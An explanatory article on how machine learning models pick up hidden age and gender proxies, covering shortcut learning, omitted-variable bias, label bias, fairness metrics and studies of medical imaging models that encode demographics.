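# Detecting hidden age and gender proxies in machine learning models

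## What a demographic proxy is and how it differs from an obvious artefact

A demographic proxy is an input to a machine learning model, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a personal characteristic such as age or gender and lets the model's output depend on it. A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples, and those rules can use anything in the examples that helps predict the answer. A hiring model that never receives an applicant's gender can still score women and men differently, because a first name or a pattern of past jobs indicates gender. Age and gender are protected attributes, which are personal characteristics that should not improperly influence a decision.

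An artefact is a plainer kind of fault than a proxy, as an example from medical imaging shows. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a hospital tag in the image. Such a tag can predict the diagnosis if one hospital's patients have arthritis more often than another's. The tag is an artefact, a feature with "no meaningful connection" to the task that happens to predict the label (the recorded answer) in the training data.

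Something similar has happened with real images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance.) A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from the two sites, partly because it detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The pneumonia model trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from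 a third hospital system, in Indiana.

A model that looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, may rely partly on signs of the patient's age. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) studied this risk in the NIH images, where patients with effusion were 51.3 years old on average and patients without it 48.2. Age is harder to dismiss than an obvious artefact such as a hospital tag, because the risk of many diseases changes with age, and a model that takes account of it may be more accurate overall. But a model that relies on signs of age may miss an effusion in a young patient, because those signs make effusion seem less likely.

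Artefacts can be hidden, and proxies can be visible. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with near certainty. Subtle differences in equipment or image processing may have left traces across the whole image. Such traces are artefacts because they have no medical meaning, and judging that takes medical knowledge.

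### Shortcuts, encoding and use

Both X-ray models may have learned a shortcut, a prediction rule that works on the training data but relies on a correlation the developers didn't intend the model to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Any reliance on an artefact counts as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues argue that this test is too blunt for age, because part of age's effect on a diagnosis may be biological and useful. They count the effect of age as a shortcut when it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Researchers disagree about how much improvement would justify the reliance.

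A model can also contain information about age without using it. A neural network turns an image into intermediate numbers, called its internal representation, before it produces an answer. The model encodes an attribute if this representation contains information about it, whether or not that information affects predictions. It uses the attribute if the encoded information causally affects predictions, so that changing only that information would change the answer. Brown and colleagues stress that a model must encode age before it can use age as a shortcut, but that encoding alone does not prove it does so. A network that represents the chest in fine detail may carry traces of age as a by-product.

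### From one column to many weak clues

A model depends on gender most simply when the data's gender column is one of its inputs and its output changes with that column. Anyone with a list of the inputs can see that this is possible.

A single-feature proxy is one step removed from this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a name on a résumé. The developer may have included the name only to tell the files apart, yet it often reveals gender. Deleting the name removes that particular proxy.

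A proxy can also be spread over many features, each of which reveals little alone. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of browsing history, where one website visit is weak evidence of a person's gender but several hundred together can be strong evidence. Images are an extreme case, since a single pixel carries almost no information about age but the whole picture can carry a good deal. In such cases, a reviewer won't find a single suspicious input to remove, and removing any one input changes little.

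### How a real correlation misleads

A correlation can be real and still be a bad basis for judging someone. The most familiar reason is that it holds for the group but not for the individual. Ceccon and colleagues report that in a German credit dataset often used to study fairness, 72.8% of people over 25 are labelled "good" credit risks, against 57.9% of those aged 25 or under. A lender who knew only applicants' ages would be right to expect more bad risks in the younger group. But more than half of the younger people were good risks, and a model that lowers every young applicant's score lowers theirs too.

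The same thing happens in medicine to patients who are unusual for their disease. Brown and colleagues mention men with breast cancer and dark-skinned people with melanoma. If a model raises the score of anyone who looks old, it will tend to raise false alarms among healthy older patients and miss disease in younger ones. It may also give too little weight to direct evidence in the image, which amounts to stereotyping.

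Some correlations reflect past unequal treatment. In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a program to sort its applications and trained it on earlier admission files. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the people who had made the earlier selections were biased against both groups. Being male did correlate with admission in those files, but the school mistook this result of the selectors' decisions for evidence about the applicants.

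This kind of problem often comes from the label. Label bias is a systematic difference between groups in how well the recorded label measures what it stands for. The medical school wanted suitable students, but its label was "admitted". Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, delayed trains will make them late more often, and they will be rated as worse employees even when they do the job better. In health records, some illnesses will go undiagnosed in a group with poor access to doctors, and the people who have them will be labelled "healthy".

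A correlation may also hold only in one place or period. Zech and colleagues did not set out to study age, but the X-rays they collected provide an example. Mount Sinai's patients were 63.2 years old on average and NIH's were 46.9, and pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common at Mount Sinai. In the pooled images, age therefore predicts pneumonia partly because the older patients went to the hospital with more pneumonia. A model that learned this correlation would also apply it to X-rays from Indiana, where it would have no basis. The difference in rates may itself be partly due to labelling, because Mount Sinai's cases were labelled positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

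Change over time has a similar effect. Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, an interactive explainer with simulated students, describes a college whose sexist culture once led to lower grades for women. A model trained on data from those years learns to predict lower grades for women than for men, and it continues to do so after the culture improves.

### Demographic parity and separation

Demographic parity and separation are two ways to measure whether a model treats groups differently. Demographic parity means that the model makes favourable decisions at the same rate for every group. Separation, also called equalised odds, means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same for every group. For a hiring model, the true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants it shortlists, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists.

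Here are invented decisions on 200 applicants. "Qualified" is what the employer's records state about each person.

| | Qualified, shortlisted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 | 100 |
| Women | 32 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 100 |

The model shortlists 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 men (56%) and 32 + 12 = 44 of the 100 women (44%), so demographic parity fails. Separation holds because the true positive rate is 80% for both men (48/60) and women (32/40), and the false positive rate is 20% for both men (8/40) and women (12/60).

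The two measures give different results because the records list 60% of the men as qualified and only 40% of the women. If q is the qualified share of a group, the model's shortlisting rate for that group is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which rises with q. Whenever q differs between groups, a model that satisfies separation will violate demographic parity, unless it shortlists qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless. Brown and colleagues chose separation for their X-ray models because, if age affects who has the disease, there is no reason to expect equal rates of diagnosis at every age.

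US enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. This rough threshold, called the four-fifths rule, comes from the guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). In the table the ratio is 44/56, or about 79%, which is just below the threshold. The guidelines do not apply to age discrimination, and the EEOC may withdraw them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed them among the rules that the agency plans to rescind, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute that makes employers liable for unjustified disparities would remain in force.

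Separation depends on the accuracy of the "qualified" column, even though it looks like the better measure in this example. Suppose that past managers undervalued women, and that 60 of the 100 women were qualified, but the records wrongly list 20 of them as unqualified. When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately add label bias to a dataset, they set a "flip factor", the share of a disadvantaged group's positive labels that they change to negative; here it would be 20/60, or one third. If the model shortlists those 20 women at the same 20% rate as the other women recorded as unqualified, it picks 4 of them. The real true positive rate for women is then (32 + 4)/60 = 60%, against 80% for men, although the rates calculated from the records would still be equal.

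### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs. This prevents the model from using the attribute directly, but not indirectly. The approach once seemed sufficient because people assumed that a model could not apply different rules to women and men unless its inputs identified who was a woman.

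Researchers gave up on removing the attribute because the remaining inputs usually hold the same information. Ceccon and colleagues call this a redundant encoding of the attribute, which here means an encoding in the data, not inside the model. When Google PAIR hides the students' gender in the college example, the model can still give women lower scores because it has enough other details about each student to reconstruct gender. Brown and colleagues' chest X-ray networks encoded a patient's age without requiring it as an input.

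Deleting the protected attribute can even make matters worse. In a second simulated college in Google PAIR's explainer, household income takes the place of the protected attribute, and an alumni interviewer underrates students from poorer homes, although income makes no difference to their college grades. A model given only the interviewer's ratings repeats the error, while one also given income can learn that the ratings are too high for rich students and correct them, becoming fairer and more accurate. If the developer removes the attribute from the records as well as the inputs, nobody can fill in a table like the one above to see how the groups fared.

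## How a model learns age or gender from other inputs

When a developer removes gender from a model's inputs, gender's effects usually remain in the outcomes that the model learns to predict. Training then attributes those effects to the inputs that correlate with gender. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It is easiest to follow in linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adding up the results.

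### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that an outcome y depends on an input x and on a person's gender z:

y = βx + γz + error

Here β is the effect of x, γ is the effect of gender, and the error covers everything else and is unrelated to x. A constant term would not change the argument.

If the developer drops z and fits y to x alone, the coefficient on x is Cov(x, y)/Var(x). The variance, Var(x), measures how much x differs between people, and the covariance, Cov(x, y), measures how far x and y rise and fall together. Substituting the expression for y gives

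Cov(x, y) = β·Var(x) + γ·Cov(x, z)

because the error has no covariance with x. Dividing by Var(x) turns the coefficient on x into

β + γ·Cov(x, z)/Var(x)

The second term is the bias. It disappears only if gender has no effect on the outcome or x has no correlation with gender.

Suppose a company trains a model to predict the marks that past raters gave applicants. Half the applicants are women, and 40% of the women have a career gap, compared with 10% of the men. Gaps themselves have no effect on the marks, so β = 0. But the raters marked women 10 points lower than men, so γ = −10, where z is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. If men averaged 70 points and women 60, 200 applicants would divide as follows.

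| | Women | Men | Share who are women | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 40 | 10 | 80% | 62 |
| No career gap | 60 | 90 | 40% | 66 |

Applicants with a gap averaged 4 points lower than the others, only because a larger share of them were women. The formula gives the same result. Women with a gap make up 0.20 of all applicants, so Cov(x, z) = 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.075. Var(x) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the difference is −10 × 0.075/0.1875 = −4.

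A model that receives only the career gap will therefore predict 62 for anyone who has one and 66 for anyone who does not. Women's predictions average 0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 66 = 64.4, and men's average 0.1 × 62 + 0.9 × 66 = 65.6, so women's average is 1.2 points lower. A man with a gap also loses points because his record looks more like a woman's. His prediction is 62, which is 8 points below the average mark that raters gave to men.

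The figure of 1.2 is 10 times the R² from a regression of gender on the career gap, which is the share of the variation in gender that the gap accounts for. With two variables, R² equals the squared correlation, here 0.075²/(0.1875 × 0.25) = 0.12. The predictions for women and men differ by γ·R² because the difference is the coefficient on x, γ·Cov(x, z)/Var(x), multiplied by the difference in their gap rates, Cov(x, z)/Var(z). The same holds for any number of inputs that have no effect of their own, if R² comes from a regression of gender on all of them together. The better the inputs predict gender, the more of the raters' bias passes into the predictions.

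Real inputs often have an effect of their own, which makes the bias harder to recognise. If career gaps really lowered marks by 2 points, the model's coefficient would be −6, and you couldn't tell from that number alone that 4 of the 6 points were bias. If gaps raised marks by 4 points, the two effects would cancel, and the model would appear not to use gaps.

Adding gender back as an input would change the coefficient on the career gap from −4 to 0. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses this kind of change in a test for proxies. But with gender included, the model would lower women's predicted marks by the full 10 points. Adding household income made the predictions fairer in Google PAIR's simulated college, where the students' grades were accurate. In this example the marks are biased, so a model with more information about gender reproduces them more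 closely.

Some models would use the proxy even if they also received gender. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a model that uses a proxy because the protected attribute is missing from one that uses every correlated input it receives. His example of the second kind is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so tends to spread an effect over several inputs. In the career-gap example, if the penalty added to the mean squared error is 0.05 times the sum of the squared coefficients, a model with both inputs subtracts 8.2 points for being a woman and another 0.6 for having a gap.

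### How weak proxies add up

A career gap is a fairly strong clue to gender in this example, but many much weaker clues can together have a larger effect. Suppose a model receives 100 yes/no features, each true of 55% of women and 45% of men, and independent of one another within each group. Each feature's correlation with gender is only 0.1, and guessing a person's gender from one feature would be right 55% of the time.

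Counting the true features is far more informative. Women have 55 true features on average and men have 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 in each group. Guessing "woman" when the count is above 50, "man" when it is below 50, and tossing a coin at exactly 50 is right about 84% of the time, because 50 is about one standard deviation from each group's average.

The effect on predictions grows as features are added. One feature has an R² of 0.01 for gender, so if raters marked women 10 points lower, a model with that feature alone would predict scores 0.1 points lower for women. All 100 features together have an R² of about 0.50, which raises the difference to 5 points. A model with only 25 of the features could identify gender about 69% of the time.

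Real features usually overlap more than these do. For example, someone who visits one website about pregnancy is likely to visit others, so each further visit adds less information. 100 real features with correlations of 0.1 might therefore identify gender less well.

A neural network or a decision tree can use combinations of features that a linear model would miss. For example, two yes/no features might always match for women and always differ for men, with each feature true of half of each group. Neither feature alone would correlate with gender, but the pair would reveal it perfectly. Tschantz mentions this kind of risk when he describes a proxy made of features that each "look innocent" alone.

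### When the label measures the wrong thing

In the career-gap example, the label was biased because it recorded raters' unfair decisions about women. Label bias can also come from a choice that seems reasonable, such as using the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented this in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The paper studied race, but the same bias could affect an age group or gender whose care costs less than that of equally ill patients in other groups.

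The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for a programme that offered help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

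Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and medical records. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients at the same score.

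This happened because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poorer access to care, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

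They then trained three new models that differed only in the label, again without race as an input. For the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, the table shows their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and how many of them were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
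| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are plausible measures of who needs help, and the models differed only moderately in how well they found costly or sick patients. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first label to the last. This is good evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, because the inputs and the training method stayed the same.

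The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) gives a formal condition for an unbiased label. If the true outcome causes the recorded label, as illness causes spending, then the label should not depend on a person's group once the true outcome is known. The $1,801 difference violates this condition. Sometimes the recorded label causes the outcome that matters, as when a school predicts attendance to find students who will learn little. The condition is then reversed, so students with the same attendance should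 learn the same amount regardless of group.

Developers may try to make a model fairer by fitting it more closely to each group, for instance by training a separate model for women. This can correct real errors if the label is accurate, but Mhasawade and colleagues point out that it can introduce unfairness in the true outcome if the label is biased. An audit that relies on the same label may miss this unfairness.

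### Why biased labels need proxies

When a model does not receive gender as an input, biased labels can lower its scores for women specifically only if its other inputs help distinguish women from men. The formula γ·R² expresses this for linear regression, and Ceccon and colleagues found support for it in experiments on real datasets. They altered some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, trained models on the altered data and tested them against the original labels. To measure the strength of the proxies, they trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the other inputs and calculated its AUC.

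The table gives results for four of their datasets. Its last three columns show the gap, in percentage points, between the two groups' true positive rates as the share of altered labels rises.

| Dataset and attribute | AUC for identifying the group | Original labels | 20% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
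| German credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The gap in true positive rate between the groups grew most where the proxies were strongest. In the Folktables data, the model could not easily distinguish the people whose labels had been altered, so the rate fell for both groups and the gap hardly changed.

Comparing datasets is weak evidence by itself because they differ in size and subject as well as in their proxies. The results for age also varied widely between training runs, and only the increase to 25 points was statistically significant. In a second, more convincing experiment, Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the input that correlated most with the protected attribute and retrained the model. In both the Adult and the Folktables data, altered labels widened the gap less as the remaining inputs revealed less about the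 group.

### When the data distort the correlation

Label bias changes the γ in the formula, but unrepresentative data can also distort Cov(x, z), the relationship between an input and gender. Suppose that 60% of the women in the company's files have a career gap, compared with 40% of the women who apply. The raters' bias stays at 10 points. Cov(x, z) rises to 0.125 and Var(x) to 0.2275, so the model now subtracts 5.5 points for a gap instead of 4. Among real applicants, it predicts 1.65 points less for women than for men on average, compared with 1.2 before.

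Text and images from the internet misrepresent how age relates to gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares the apparent ages of women and men online with US census data, which show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In about 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, women appeared younger than men in every source.

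Some of the evidence used ages that people or software had judged from faces, and those judgements might be biased. For celebrities, the researchers could use real dates of birth. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on average in images from IMDb, a film and television database, and 3.3 years younger in images from Wikipedia. The records can therefore be correct for every person shown and still misrepresent the population, because the people on these websites are a selected group.

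Guilbeault and colleagues also matched Google images for 867 occupations to the census. They compared ages by industry because the census does not publish figures by age and gender for each occupation. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but the images showed men as older. The images also exaggerated other age differences.

The researchers found the same association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early model from OpenAI, they measured how closely each of 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" or "chief of staff", was associated with men and with old age. The correlation between the two measures was 0.87. These models learn from large amounts of online text, so the association is not limited to pictures.

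A further experiment tested how this association affects the way a language model writes and judges résumés. In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o mini model, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants with female or male names in 54 occupations. They chose names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. Compared with the résumés for male names, those for female names had an age 1.6 years lower, a graduation date 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less experience. The name thus acted as a proxy for gender, and the model derived an age from it.

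ChatGPT then scored these résumés, and others it had written without a specified name, from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years that comes to 1.2 points, which is small but could affect who reaches the top of a long list. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men. The older applicants' résumés probably listed more experience, so their higher scores do not show that the model rewarded age itself.

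The study does not establish which training data produced the behaviour and leaves the causes to future research. GPT-4o mini is also several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

### Why training favours easily extracted features

Omitted-variable bias depends on how much information an input carries, but neural networks are also sensitive to how easily they can extract that information. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. A large patch of colour is more available than a faint line, even if both predict the label equally well.

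To separate the effects of predictivity and availability, the researchers built artificial datasets with a "core" feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that agreed at most 90% of the time. They then made the shortcut feature more available by multiplying its size in the input. They compared the trained models with a statistically optimal classifier, which would give each feature only the weight its predictivity justifies.

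When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was available enough, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, they relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's. The bias toward the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models had little of it, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

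The researchers also proved a version of this result for a simplified network with one hidden layer. If two features are equally predictive, a network that uses ReLUs, a common type of nonlinear unit, is always more sensitive to the more available feature, while a linear network is not. The proof assumes a very wide network and uses approximations, so it helps explain the experiments but does not guarantee that every model behaves this way.

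Hermann and colleagues found similar results with photographs. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to tell waterbirds from land birds while varying how often the background matched the bird. As the match became more frequent, the classifier made many more errors on birds in front of the wrong background, far more than the optimal classifier would. Accuracy on those images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, covered parts of the background or removed its colour, which showed that the background had influenced the classifier partly because it filled so much of the picture.

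These experiments used other shortcuts, but they suggest why an image model might rely on age or gender. Signs of age and sex may extend over a whole chest X-ray, in the bones, soft tissue and body outline, while a small effusion occupies one corner. If the size of the signal matters as much here as it did in the bird experiments, a network could rely on age more than its correlation with the disease justifies.

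*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature partly by how easily a model learns it. A feature is a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more. The difference is visible in examples where the two features point to different answers, such as an X-ray of a young patient with an effusion.

Such examples are rare in most training data, which adds to the problem. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed what happens when most training examples share a misleading attribute. They divided what a network learns into separate patterns. In a very wide network, the remaining error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ is a number specific to the pattern. If λ is four times as large for one pattern as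 for another, the error in the faster pattern falls to about 2% of its starting value in the time the error in the slower one takes to fall to 37%. Patterns that match large clusters of similar examples have larger λ, so the network learns them first.

More training does not necessarily remove the imbalance. Lim and colleagues calculated each pattern's weight in a fully trained linear network. In a simple case, where the clusters lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the centre of the data, the weight is π/(V + π), where π is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variation within clusters. With V = 0.5, a cluster that holds 45% of the examples has a weight of 0.47, and one that holds 5% has a weight of 0.09. With V = 0.01, meaning the examples in each cluster are almost identical, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Common cases therefore dominate more when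 examples within a cluster vary more, as they usually do in real data.

This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models had little bias, because Hermann's team varied how prominent a feature was in each input, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples shared it.

Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks trained on real images, including celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. The CelebA task was to decide whether a person had blond hair, and most of the blond people were women. Maps of the image regions behind each pattern showed that the patterns with the largest λ depended more on the edges of the face and the background than on the hair. The shape of a face can indicate gender, so the network may have used gender as a shortcut, but the maps alone cannot separate gender from other information in the same regions.

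## Why ordinary checks miss a demographic proxy

Before releasing a model, a developer will normally measure its accuracy on held-out data (examples kept back from training), review some of its decisions, and perhaps test it on data from another source. These checks catch many artefacts, but a proxy for age or gender can pass them all, for five reasons. None of these reasons holds in every case, and some artefacts are as hard to find as any proxy.

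### The test data contain the same correlation

Developers usually create held-out data by splitting one dataset at random, so a correlation in the training data also appears in the held-out data. Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 100 older and 100 younger patients, and 60 of the older patients and 40 of the younger ones are ill. A rule that ignores the X-ray and calls every older patient ill and every younger patient healthy is right about 60 patients in each group, so it is 60% accurate. But it finds all 60 ill older patients and none of the 40 ill younger ones. It will again be about 60% accurate on new patients from the same hospital.

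A real model would combine age with evidence from the image, and a stronger correlation between age and the condition can then make the model look better. Brown and colleagues removed from their data some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, until the average ages of patients with and without effusion differed by 11.2 years instead of 3.1. The mean AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen an improvement, even though the models became much less fair by age.

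In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Models trained in the standard way did well on held-out images from the same hospital, but their error rates for patients aged 18–40 and 80–100 differed by as much as 30 percentage points.

A model that relies on a hospital tag passes this kind of test just as easily. A test at another hospital usually exposes the problem, like the one in Indiana where Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did worse. Such a test is less useful for age, because many diseases are more common in older people everywhere. The rule in the example would keep its 60% accuracy at any hospital with the same rates of illness. When Yang and colleagues tried their models on other hospitals' images, the models most accurate in Boston also tended to be most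 accurate elsewhere. But in 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A test at another hospital can still expose a proxy if the correlation is local, like the one between age and pneumonia in Zech and colleagues' pooled images. Even the original held-out data would expose the rule in the example if the developer calculated results separately by age, because the rule finds 100% of ill older patients and 0% of ill younger ones. But an artefact can go undetected in an outside test if both hospitals share it. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, caution that their two hospitals mostly used the same make of ultrasound machine, which may have helped their models work at both.

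### People may not be able to see the signal

A person checking X-rays can notice a tag in the corner but may be unable to see signs of a patient's age, sex or race. The best-known evidence, which concerns race, comes from *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained neural networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists had generally believed to be almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

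The researchers found no simple explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. When the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density, the networks did about as well as before.

They then degraded the X-rays to see when the networks would fail. The table's figures for 4 × 4 pixels and for parts of the image come from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study.

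| Chest X-rays given to the network | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| At least 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 0.63–0.66 |
| Random noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| Any one ninth of the image removed | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one ninth of the image, from the top row | 0.87–0.88 |
| Only one ninth of the image, from the bottom row | 0.60–0.75 |

The network identified race better than chance even from images of 4 × 4 pixels, which are sixteen grey squares. In another test, the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail. The networks still identified race well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. The information was spread so widely that nobody could have found it by checking one region at a time.

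Gichoya and colleagues did not measure how well radiologists do at this task. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three radiologists to judge sex, age group and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. The researchers also tested a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. They could identify women from its internal representation with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18–40 with 0.94, and Black patients with 0.78. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the researchers used labelled examples to extract this information, while the radiologists had no practice.

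Practice did not help people much in telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a network that did this with 82.9% accuracy. They also found a visible clue, the angle between certain blood vessels, and built an online quiz to teach it. After a tutorial and 50 practice images with feedback, 210 participants averaged 54% on 50 new images, and the best scored around 70%. Ophthalmologists did not do significantly better than the other participants.

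Other teams have confirmed that networks can recognise sex and age from photographs of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 for sex. Their model was still 77% accurate on photographs they had excluded for poor quality. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, estimated age with an average error of 4.5 to 6.3 years, depending on the image type. Hidden signals also occur outside images. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

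The results for race are more disputed. Duffy and colleagues trained models on ultrasound videos of the heart. At a second hospital, the models identified sex with an AUC of 0.85 and estimated age to within about 9 years on average, but the AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71. When the researchers altered the training data so that race coincided more or less closely with age or sex, the AUC for race varied from 0.53 to 0.85. A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it is recognising age or sex. Similar changes had little effect on the results for age and sex.

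Some of the racial signal in X-rays may also come from how staff take the images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), an expert panel examined visible features linked to a model's predictions of race. The panel thought two of them, the apparent volume of the upper lungs and the height of the collarbone, might depend on whether staff had used a portable machine at the bedside. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites further evidence that the position of the patient and machine matters, and that a count of the grey levels in an X-ray is enough to identify race without any anatomical information. Gichoya and colleagues had thought that differences in imaging were unlikely to explain their results, because two of their datasets each came from a single place that used the same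 procedures for everyone.

A model trained to detect disease may contain much less information about race than one trained to recognise race. Banerjee and colleagues identified race from a disease model's internal representation with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen obtained only 0.64 after taking several precautions, such as using only frontal X-rays and one image per patient. Neither result shows that the model uses this information. How to establish whether a model does so is an open question, according to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023).

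Some proxies are easy to see, such as a first name on a résumé, but some artefacts are not. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital where an X-ray was taken in almost every part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues added a background blur to some of their images, which was harder to detect than a tag even with heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model.

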